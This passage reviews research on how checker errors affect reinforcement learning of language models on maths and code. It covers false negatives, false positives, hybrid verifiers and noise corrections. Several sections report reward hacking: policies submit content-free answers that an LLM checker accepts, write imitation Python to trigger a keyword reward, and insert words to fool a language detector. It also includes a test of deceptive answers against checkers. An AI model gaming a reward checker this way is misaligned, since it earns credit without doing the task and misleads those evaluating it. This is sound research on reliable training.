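For the main experiment, the researchers selected 5,000 Big-Math questions on which the checker had misread answers. They trained both Qwen models on these questions, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with Prime Verifier followed by TinyV. In a third run, they used Prime Verifier with 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, a dataset whose answers are easy to check.

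Existing benchmarks also favour answers that are easy to check, so the researchers built their own, HardVerify-Math. It has 250 questions: 115 from OlympiadBench, 10 from MATH and 125 from Big-Math. Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct answer to each of them. A language model grades the answers on this benchmark, and Prime Verifier grades those on the other three.

| Starting model | Training questions and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
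| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math, with TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 | 54.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math, rules only | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 | 51.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR, rules only | 53.01 | 72.60 | 38.55 | 32.54 | 49.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math, with TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 | 59.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math, rules only | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 | 57.17 |
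| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR, rules only | 55.82 | 78.00 | 56.63 | 36.11 | 56.64 |

TinyV raised the average score by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Almost all of the first model's gain came from HardVerify-Math, where it improved by 10 points. Its average on the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points. The second model's average on those three rose by 1.6 points, mostly because of AMC, a set of problems from US school competitions.

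The gains on the ordinary benchmarks are small enough to be noise. One percentage point on MATH500 is five questions. The AMC scores are multiples of 1/83, so Qwen2.5-7B's loss there is one question and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain is four. On OlympiadBench, one model gained slightly and the other lost slightly. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs, which is needed to judge differences this small.

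The HardVerify-Math gains are harder to dismiss because both models improved, by 10.0 and 6.4 points, or about 25 and 16 questions. The gains also make sense, since TinyV rewards correct answers to this type of question that the rules alone would often penalise.

However, a language model did the grading, and the policy had been trained to produce answers that another language model, TinyV, would accept. TinyV was trained on labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini. If the grader is lenient about the same things as those two models, a policy could score higher by writing answers they tend to accept, without solving more problems. The paper doesn't identify the grader. A person could settle the question fairly easily by marking the 250 answers from each policy without knowing which policy wrote them.

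An alternative to TinyV is to avoid questions whose answers are hard to verify, as the DeepScaleR run did. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that run and TinyV both averaged 56.9 on the three ordinary benchmarks. The DeepScaleR run scored 13 points lower on HardVerify-Math, but any policy with little practice on such questions would do worse there. Training on Big-Math with the rules alone gave a HardVerify-Math score 7 points higher than DeepScaleR's, so about half of TinyV's advantage on that benchmark comes from the questions and not from the reviewer. A developer who only cares about problems with short numerical answers could reasonably skip both the hard-to-verify questions and the reviewer.

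The experiment's setup also favoured TinyV. All the training questions had known misreadings and came from the dataset that supplied TinyV's real examples. On a typical maths dataset, the rules would make fewer errors for TinyV to correct, and on unfamiliar questions it might correct fewer of them.

### How often TinyV accepts wrong answers

TinyV reviews only rejections, so it can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse. This means it can add false positives but can't remove any. Xu and colleagues don't report its false-positive rate, so the number it adds is unknown. The model's Hugging Face page, *TinyV 1.5B* by zhangchenxu, lists training settings but no accuracy figures.

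The reviewer's false positive rate matters most on hard questions, where most of the rejected answers really are wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 70 out of 100 responses are wrong and 30 are correct, but the rules accept only 10 of the correct ones and misread the other 20. A reviewer that recovers 90% of the misread answers adds 18 correct responses. If it also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, it adds 7 false positives. A fifth of all rewarded responses are then wrong, even though the reviewer is 90% accurate on both correct and wrong answers.

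*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that this is a practical concern. In its programming experiments, where a language model judged every response, a judge with high recall did not always provide useful rewards. The paper says that its results don't refute the value of reducing false negatives, and its setup differs from TinyV's.

Some indirect evidence suggests that TinyV's errors did little harm here. Policies have learned to get wrong answers accepted by larger model-based checkers, and a policy that had learned to do this with TinyV would probably have scored worse on the benchmarks that Prime Verifier grades. Those scores held steady or rose slightly on average after about 470 training steps. A longer run would give the policy more time to learn to exploit TinyV's errors. The simplest safeguard would be to measure the false-positive rate on the policy's own wrong answers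 at several points during training.

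## Adding a language model behind the rules

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the false positives that TinyV's evaluation left out. As in TinyV, they put a language model behind a rule-based checker, but they tried several models and compared the reward with a separate judge's verdicts during training. With one of the models behind the checker, the policy learned to collect rewards without answering the questions. The paper first appeared in May 2025 as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*.

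### What three rule-based checkers miss

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets and collected two responses to each from a pool of four models, 8,000 responses in all. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each response by comparing its answer with the reference. To test the labels, two people independently judged 1,000 examples. GPT-4o's F1 score against them was 0.98. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.)

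They then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of the strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. One was Math-Verify, one came from the evaluation code for Alibaba's Qwen maths models, and one ships with the training library verl and mostly matches strings. A separate test used general science questions, from fields such as physics and finance. The table shows each checker's recall:

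| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision was about 99% or higher on all four maths datasets. The paper's headline recall of 86% is the average for verl's checker, the weakest of the three. The other two average 92% and 93%. Math-Verify therefore marks about 7% of correct maths answers wrong, rather than the 14% implied by the headline figure.

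Some of the misread answers can be matched to the reference with algebra alone. In one case, the reference answer was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4", and the model had written it out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. Whether others match depends on the question, as with 45° when the reference answer is π/4. In science, where answers are more varied, all three checkers accepted fewer than 60% of correct answers.

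### Why recall falls as models get stronger

Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on the two models that reason at length, lower than on the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to hard questions, which only strong models solve and whose answers tend to be the kind that rules wrongly reject.

As an invented example, suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a checker accepts 98% of correct answers to the easy questions but only 80% to the hard ones. A weak model solves 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, so 90% of its correct answers are to easy questions, and the checker's recall is 96%. A strong model solves 95% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, and recall drops to 90%, although the checker is the same and neither model has changed how it writes.

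Huang and colleagues compared different models, which also differ in style, rather than stages of one policy's training. Recall would rise again if a policy learned to avoid notation the checker can't parse, so it doesn't necessarily fall steadily during training.

### The hybrid checker

In the hybrid checker, as in TinyV's default setup, a language model re-examines only the answers the rules reject. Applying the rules first saves time and also improves recall. When DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model judged every DeepScaleR response by itself, it recognised only 77% of the correct answers, compared with 94% for Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues found that small models can overthink easy comparisons. When the same model checked only the answers Math-Verify rejected, the two together recognised 97%.

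The rejected responses are hard for the second checker to judge, because most of them are wrong and the correct ones look unusual. When the researchers accepted rejected responses at random, 17% were correct, so roughly one rejection in six was a misreading. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with no special training found 59% of the misread answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct.

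### Two points in maths and seven questions in science

For the main training runs, Huang and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the second checker. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. The trained model averaged 55.0 on six maths benchmarks with Math-Verify alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. The hybrid added 25.7% to the training time.

Nearly two thirds of the gain came from two of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024 (up 5.1 points) and Minerva Math (up 3.7). Each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs, so one comparison of this size wouldn't be very convincing.

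But the result held with a different second checker, general-verifier, which another team had trained to compare answers. Training with it gave a score of 57.0 on the same benchmarks, and on Skywork-OR1 it raised the average from 58.7 to 60.6. The evaluation code also appears to be rule-based. If so, these gains can't come from a lenient grader, though the gains on TinyV's own benchmark might have.

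The gap was larger in science. After training on general science questions, the policy scored 41.4 on GPQA-Diamond with Math-Verify alone and 45.0 with general-verifier behind it. Huang and colleagues conclude that a bigger dataset doesn't fix false negatives and that a more varied one may make them worse. That is plausible, since Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct science answers. But GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 3.6-point gap is seven questions.

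The rules alone also did strikingly well. The untrained policy scored 36.4, so training with Math-Verify alone added 5.0 points, compared with 8.6 for the hybrid, even though Math-Verify missed more than half of the correct answers.

### A more accurate checker that the policy exploited

Huang and colleagues then trained the second checker, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They had it judge responses to 1,000 DeepScaleR questions several times each, then fine-tuned it on the about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o. On the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

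The researchers then trained with it and had GPT-4o score the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. For about 450 steps, the reward and GPT-4o's score moved together. Then the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's score fell, and the policy's benchmark results collapsed. The best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely better than with the rules alone. On Skywork-OR1, the same thing happened around step 400, and the best checkpoint was 3.2 points worse than with the rules. In science, the divergence began after about 200 steps, and the policy never did better than the untrained model.

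The policy had learned to submit final answers with no mathematical content, and the checker accepted them. The rules rejected these answers, but in a hybrid, a rejection by the rules only sends the answer to the language model. The hybrid's high measured precision did not protect against this, because the researchers had measured it on genuine attempts.

GRPO makes false positives more common. Suppose all eight responses to a hard question are wrong, but the checker accepts one. That response gets the maximum advantage of +2.65, so the policy produces more like it. If a trick that doesn't depend on the question got it accepted, the same trick works on other questions too. False negatives don't create this feedback loop, because the penalty makes the misread response rarer.

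The reward curve alone does not distinguish this from success. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. The training record contains the questions, the responses and the checker's verdicts, and it would be identical whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. No program given only this record can tell the two cases apart, so detecting false positives requires outside information about correctness. Here, GPT-4o's scores provided it. Someone who read a few dozen responses would also have noticed the problem, but their judgment of the answers would be outside information too.

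### Checkers that output only a verdict

Huang and colleagues paired 471 DeepScaleR problems with 13 kinds of deceptive answer to see which checkers a policy might exploit. Checkers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were generally easier to fool. Larger checkers tended to be harder to fool, but size was not a reliable guide. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the deceptive answers on average, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a maths model of the same size, accepted 12.0%.

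xVerify, a family of models that output only a verdict, was the most robust. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter version as the second checker. At the checkpoints they report, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score through step 550. The policy's AIME 2024 score rose from 6.9% to 21.7%, slightly above the main hybrid run's 20.4%, but the score moved by two or three points between checkpoints, so the difference means little. They report no other benchmark scores for this run.

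This table combines the static tests on DeepScaleR with the training results. The second and third columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, and show what each model adds to Math-Verify per 1,000 correct responses:

| Second checker | Misread answers recovered | Wrong answers newly accepted | Deceptive answers accepted | Policy's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
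| None | 0 | 0 | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 33 | 9 | 12.3% | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 38 | 12 | 18.8% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier | 52 | 1 | 7.7% | 57.0 |
| xVerify 3B | 42 | 3 | 0.4% | not reported |

Huang and colleagues suggest that a checker that writes out its reasoning is easier to deceive than one that gives only a verdict, because a deceptive answer can steer the reasoning. That may be right, but xVerify's training data was also much more varied than the fine-tuned DeepSeek model's. *xVerify* (2025) describes about 43,000 training examples, with responses from many models, human checks of the harder labels, and over 1,000 patterns for rewording the answer sentence. The DeepSeek model was trained on one strong model's genuine attempts at 1,000 questions, so it probably had little practice at rejecting answers with no content. Training one model on the same data with and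 without written reasoning would separate the two explanations.

The general-verifier model was fine-tuned and writes out its reasoning, yet no policy exploited it in these experiments. The policy also did not exploit the original DeepSeek model, which accepted 12.3% of the deceptive answers. Huang and colleagues think their policies were too weak to discover its flaws, and warn that a stronger policy might. If giving only a verdict protects a verifier from exploitation, TinyV should be fairly safe, since it outputs only "True" or "False".

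### Large static gains, small training gains

In the table, general-verifier recovers far more misread answers than the original DeepSeek model and adds fewer errors, but the policy trained with it did no better. xVerify's developers found a similar mismatch in their own tests. Their 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 97.4%, compared with 45.6% for Math-Verify. Much of that gap comes from multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify isn't designed for, but on maths alone the scores were 95.9% and 82.6%. Using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the source of rewards raised the trained model's score by 0.8 points, from 72.2 to 73.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.4 to 61.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

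One reason is that policies learn the expected format. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in a box, which removes errors that a static test still counts.

Low accuracy can still harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above some level, though, accuracy poorly predicts which checker will train the best policy.

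Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found the same on medical, legal and financial tasks, where a language model scores each response against a list of criteria. On the hard medical questions, two checkers had nearly the same F1 score, about 0.76, measured against stronger models. Yet training with Google's Gemma 4 26B produced one of the better policies, while training with Qwen3 8B left the policy worse than before. Plesner and colleagues point out that F1 gives every criterion equal weight, while GRPO depends on how the total scores compare within a group. GRPO cancels the error if a checker overrates all eight responses equally, but if it overrates only one, that response gets an undeserved advantage.

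### When false positives are worth accepting

Adding a language model as a second checker is useful only if the rules misread enough answers, so it helps far more in general science than on integer answers like DAPO's.

The ratio of recovered answers to newly accepted wrong ones also depends on the dataset. On DeepScaleR, the original DeepSeek model recovered 33 misread answers per 1,000 correct responses and newly accepted 9 wrong ones. On Skywork-OR1, it recovered 26 and newly accepted 33 wrong ones, which is hard to justify, while general-verifier recovered 99 and newly accepted 9 wrong ones. Developers therefore need to measure the second checker on their own questions, preferably using only the responses that the rules reject. The problem is hard to see in overall precision, which was still 95% on Skywork-OR1 when the rules were combined with the DeepSeek model.

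The harm from a false positive depends mainly on whether the policy can reproduce it. If the errors are random, the exchange of fewer false negatives for more false positives may not need to be very favourable. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports programming runs with random errors in which rejecting 50% of correct programs and accepting 5% of wrong ones gave a peak score of 0.896. Swapping the two rates gave 0.878. The paper warns against concluding from such differences that precision is generally preferable. If the policy can trigger the error at will, as with the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, even a rare false positive can ruin the run. Controlled experiments with planted errors show the same danger.

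Huang and colleagues advise developers to use rules alone where both precision and recall are high, to add a language model where recall is poor, and to choose one that outputs only a verdict. Their experience suggests adding regular audits, since the fine-tuned checker worked well for hundreds of steps before the policy began to exploit it. Audits would matter more with stronger policies than the 7-billion-parameter ones in these experiments. A stronger policy produces more correct answers that the rules can wrongly reject, which makes a second checker more useful, but the policy is also more likely to learn to exploit that checker.

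## Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

An error that heavily penalises one good response may do little harm to the policy, because training averages over thousands of responses. To measure the average effect of such errors, several research groups took a checker that is almost always right and corrupted its verdicts at a known rate.

### The average effect of random errors

In the earlier example, the checker misread two of the four correct responses in a group of eight. The correct responses then got an average advantage of +0.58 (the mean of +1.73 and −0.58), and the wrong ones got −0.58. Without the misreadings, these would have been +1 and −1. The update still favours correct responses, but less strongly.

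How much less depends on the false-negative rate (FNR) and the false-positive rate (FPR). A correct response earns the reward with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns it with probability FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A perfect checker has J = 1, and a checker that ignores the answer has J = 0. If J is negative, the checker accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

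Suppose a share s of the responses to a question is correct. The mean reward is then FPR + J·s. Subtracting this mean from the expected rewards leaves J·(1 − s) for a correct response and −J·s for a wrong one. With a perfect checker, these values would be 1 − s and −s, so checker errors multiply both by J. As long as J is positive, training makes correct responses more likely on average.

False negatives alone can't reverse the direction, because without false positives J is 1 − FNR, which stays above zero unless the checker rejects every correct answer. The false-negative rate of roughly 10% estimated from TinyV's data would give a J of about 0.9.

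*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) shows that the factor is exact for Dr. GRPO. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change. In the example, J is 0.5, but the average advantage falls only to 0.58 because the standard deviation shrinks from 0.50 to 0.43. The direction still depends only on J. A correct and a wrong response to the same question differ only in their chance of acceptance, so the gap between their average advantages is J times the gap between an accepted and a rejected response.

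All this assumes that every correct response is equally likely to be misread, whatever it contains. The penalties on any one approach then cancel out on average. For example, if the checker misreads one of the eight correct responses in each group, a response gets −2.65 when it is misread and +0.38 when it isn't, so the average for any approach is zero. But if the checker misreads the same notation every time, the penalties on responses that use it don't cancel out.

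*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) illustrates the averaging with a small model trained on school-level word problems. Training used 8 responses per question, 32 questions per step and 80 steps, or about 20,000 verdicts. Flipping 10% of the verdicts did not measurably reduce performance, with two runs reaching 0.91 and 1.06 times the result with exact verdicts. Using the same noisy verdicts for selection instead of training lost 43% of the attainable gain.

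### Programs with flipped verdicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the role of J over a wider range. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems, sampling eight programs per problem. Unit tests decided whether each program was correct, and the training program then flipped verdicts at random. The researchers ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of them.

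| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training | Gain relative to perfect checker | Calculated signal at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% | 61% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% | 33% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −158% | −8% |

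The last column, which is not from the paper, applies the argument above to groups of eight and a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time. It gives the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong programs as a percentage of the gap under a perfect checker. Real problems vary in difficulty, so for positive J the column agrees with the measured gains better than one might expect.

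The third row is the closest to an answer checker that misreads answers. The checker rejected 70% of correct programs, and the policy still made 40% of the normal gain. False positives at the same J reduced the gain more. The calculation suggests that this is because the few programs accepted by a checker with no false positives stand out in their groups and get large advantages, whereas correct programs are hard to distinguish when the checker also accepts 70% of wrong ones.

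The collapse in the last row is harder to explain. A J of −0.1 should push the policy in the wrong direction only about a twelfth as hard as a perfect checker pushes it in the right one, but accuracy fell almost to zero in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating policy may write longer responses, which hit the length limit and get a reward of 0. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

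### Slower learning or a lower final score

The main theoretical claim of *Rate or Fate?* is that errors with a positive J slow learning but don't change where it ends. If so, training with J at 0.5 would take roughly twice as long to reach the same accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this, because the noisy runs with positive J were still two to six points behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what would happen later.

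The theory also implies that false negatives matter most late in training, when the policy answers most questions correctly. Under a perfect checker, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%, so the few remaining wrong answers get very large penalties. Misreading correct answers keeps the standard deviation from shrinking. With large groups and a false-negative rate of 10%, GRPO's signal is 94% as strong as it would be under a perfect checker when the policy solves a question 10% of the time, 69% as strong at a success rate of 90%, and 29% as strong at 99%.

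According to the paper's formula, the remaining error falls with training time t in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only 1/t if there are some. The paper cites this in support of its finding that false negatives are the milder error, but the formula suggests the opposite. The two results are compatible because the experiment ended at an accuracy of about 20%, long before the last stage of training, which the formula describes.

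The final score may also not stay the same in practice, because many training setups penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward signal, so a weaker signal leaves it closer to the starting model. Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both derive this result. The final score stays the same only without such a penalty.

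*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation can make up for reward errors. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school-level word problems, using both kinds of reward error. The accuracy gap persisted even with substantially more responses per question. Adding responses is different from adding training steps, so a much longer run might still close the gap, but developers have limited budgets and can't count on that.

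### Flipping whole groups and single responses

*Rate or Fate?* flipped each verdict independently. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compared this with flips that affect a whole group. It trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 programs per problem, and scored the model by the average share of unit tests it passed on 90 other problems.

In the main runs, the training program inverted all the test results in a group with probability p. Inverting every reward flips the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p, which again is J. The clean runs scored 0.890 late in training. The score was less than a point lower with 20% of groups inverted and two points lower with 30%. At 40%, the peak score was eight points below the clean peak. The 95% intervals are wide, and the one at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

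Flipping the rewards of single programs did more harm than flipping those of whole groups. With 10% noise, the peak score was 0.864 for single programs and 0.891 for whole groups, compared with 0.900 without noise, although the single-program setting had only two runs. J was 0.8 in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference, but problems that the policy has mastered may. When all 16 programs in a group pass, flipping every reward leaves them equal and the group has no effect, whereas flipping one gives that program an advantage of −3.87. A policy that passes about 90% of tests produces many groups in which every program passes.

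Answer checkers fall somewhere in between. They judge each response separately, but their errors within a group are correlated.

The same paper's runs with unequal error rates, mentioned earlier, cannot show which error is worse. For each group, the training program chose at random whether to fail every passed test and, independently, whether to pass every failed one. If it did only one, all the rewards in the group became equal and gave no learning signal. If it did both, the rewards were inverted. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the chance of any of these outcomes, so the difference in peak scores is most likely luck.

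The runs still provide some evidence about lost groups. With a false-negative rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, half the groups gave no information about correctness and another 2.5% rewarded wrong answers instead of correct ones, but the peak score was 0.896, only slightly below the 0.900 reached without reward errors. This was a single run, and its errors were unusually easy to recover from. The training program drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem lost in one pass was usually available in a later one. By contrast, an answer checker that can't parse a reference answer loses the same problem in every pass.

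### How much depends on Qwen

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO. For a random 40% of questions, they reversed the rewards of all four responses. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, because the rewards then carried no information.

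Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors in single responses to make little difference to the final result. The Python experiments found the opposite, though they used a different training method and different problems.

A second experiment by the same researchers makes the 72% less impressive. They stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". It reached 70.2% before its responses grew so long that they hit the length limit. So the model could make nearly all of the 71-point gain without any information about correctness. Accurate verdicts added less than six points to what the phrases achieved, and reversing 40% of them removed almost four of those points, or about two thirds of the verdicts' contribution. This comparison rests on peak scores from single settings.

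Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason before reinforcement learning began. They found that Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, also tolerated reward errors much less well. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped. J was still 0.4 at that error rate, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

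Qwen models may be unusual in this respect. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* cites earlier work in which Qwen models improved at maths even with incorrect reward signals. It also cites a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Replacing more of them made the trained model perform worse, by up to 11.4%. Rewarding only correct formatting gave better results than training entirely on wrong answers.

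The model trained with every reference answer wrong did about as well as the untrained one on MATH-500 when each had one attempt per problem, but worse when each had more attempts. The training seems to have made the model somewhat more consistent while reducing the range of problems it could solve at all.

It is also hard to ensure that the labels are actually wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers collected for this study were correct, because the original reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. If experimenters use a faulty checker to find wrong answers, some of those answers will be right, and the policy will look more tolerant of bad labels than it is.

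Most of the evidence on random errors comes from a few small Qwen models. *Rate or Fate?* and the test of extra computation used only Qwen models, and the most repeated runs in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* used Qwen3 8B. That paper also tested GLM4 9B, which behaved much like Qwen, and Llama 3.1 8B, which lost less than a point in a single run with 10% of groups inverted. None of these models has more than nine billion parameters. The results probably apply best to models that can already solve the problems and mainly need to do so more reliably. A model that has to discover new methods would depend more on the few correct responses it produces.

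### Errors that follow a pattern

The errors in Xin's audit were deterministic, not random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the content of the response. A policy can learn to avoid or trigger systematic errors, so their rates can change during training.

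The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could track true accuracy while training the models on corrupted verdicts. They chose a difficulty at which both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. Training lasted 500 steps, with four responses per question.

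To imitate a checker that can't read a particular format, Gupta and Joshi rejected every correct answer in a response containing `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX. Both models normally use `\[` often, but they learned to stop using it and then improved at arithmetic, reaching a similar accuracy to the clean runs. Random false negatives also mostly delayed improvement, although OLMo finished with lower accuracy when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

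A group of four responses shows how a policy learns to avoid a format. Suppose two are correct and use `\[`, one is correct and doesn't, and one is wrong. The checker misreads `\[`, so it accepts only the correct response without it. That response gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three, including the two the checker misread, get −0.58 each. While `\[` is common, the update strongly reduces the policy's use of it. Once the policy stops using `\[`, the checker makes no more errors and J returns to 1.

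In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues rejected every response in English, so nearly all correct answers were false negatives at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that misled the language-detection program. Both models then improved, though after a longer delay.

The policy can learn to avoid these rejections only if some of its correct responses lack the rejected feature, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in a domain, training on that domain can at best plateau. They didn't run this experiment, but the conclusion follows from the formula because J is 0 for those questions. The unparsable sets described earlier are an example.

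An average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed across questions. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers. If the errors are random, J is 0.9 on every question and the policy learns a little more slowly. If the checker instead rejects every correct answer to a tenth of the questions and none to the others, the average is the same for equally difficult questions, but the policy learns nothing from that tenth, however long training lasts. It can improve on those questions only through what it learns from the others. TinyV's data look more like a mixture of the two cases, since the misreadings were concentrated on certain questions but usually didn't affect every response.

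It is less clear whether a policy that learns to avoid a format also loses useful methods. Dropping `\[` does no harm, but a numerical approach tends to end in a decimal, so a policy that is penalised for decimals might use that approach less. The sums in this experiment have only one sensible method, so they can't show whether this happens. *Rate or Fate?* adds to the concern because, in its model, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start, even with a perfect checker. A rare method whose answers the checker also misreads would disappear sooner.

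False positives in the same experiments show that rewarding one feature can also reinforce a whole way of responding. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy wrote imitation Python code followed by invented output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for the clean run. None of the systematic false negatives they tested caused a similar collapse. With false positives, the policy can earn the reward without solving the problem, while false negatives only remove some of the ways to earn it by solving the problem.

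### Correcting for a known error rate

Developers who know how often a checker errs can try to restore the strength of the reward signal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections, which they call backward and forward, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

The backward correction replaces the reward r with

(r − FPR) / J

A correct response has an expected reward of 1 − FNR, so its corrected reward averages (1 − FNR − FPR)/J, which is 1. A wrong response averages (FPR − FPR)/J, which is 0. These are the rewards that a perfect checker would give. If there are no false positives and the checker misreads half of the correct answers, each accepted response gets a corrected reward of 2, which makes up for the correct responses that the checker missed, and each rejected response still gets 0.

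In standard GRPO, this has no effect if it comes before the normalisation, which cancels any shift or positive scaling of the rewards, as *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* also notes. In the group with two accepted and six rejected responses, the accepted rewards rise from 1 to 2. The mean doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.87, so the advantages stay at +1.73 for accepted responses and −0.58 for rejected ones.

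El Mansouri and colleagues therefore adjust the standard deviation as well. A simple way to do this is to estimate what the group would have looked like under a perfect checker. The checker accepted a quarter of the responses and misses half of the correct ones, so about half are probably correct, which implies a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. Using these values gives:

| Response | Perfect checker | Uncorrected | Corrected |
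| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and accepted | +1.00 | +1.73 | +3.00 |
| Correct but misread | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Average of the correct responses | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.00 |

The correction makes the averages exactly right, but it increases the penalty on the misread responses from −0.58 to −1. It can't distinguish which of the six rejected responses were correct, so it treats them all alike and compensates by giving too much credit to the two that the checker accepted. This evens out over many groups if the misreadings are random, but if the checker always misreads the same kind of response, the correction penalizes that kind more heavily.

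El Mansouri and colleagues report gains of up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in programming. But Gupta and Joshi point out that the training behind these gains omitted GRPO's usual clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points. Some of the gains may therefore come from the correction compensating for the missing clipping.

The forward correction leaves the reward alone and changes the weight of each response in the update. It requires only the false-negative rate. In its simplest form, an accepted response gets a weight of FNR and a rejected one gets −(1 − FNR). A correct response then averages

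(1 − FNR)·FNR − FNR·(1 − FNR) = 0

while a wrong response averages −J. Training leaves correct responses alone on average and makes wrong ones less likely, which raises the success rate. Because nothing is divided by J, a checker with a very small J doesn't make the updates explode, as it would under the backward correction, where a J of 0.1 multiplies every reward by ten. But the misread response is again on the wrong side. With a false-negative rate of 10%, its weight is −0.9, the same as for a wrong answer.

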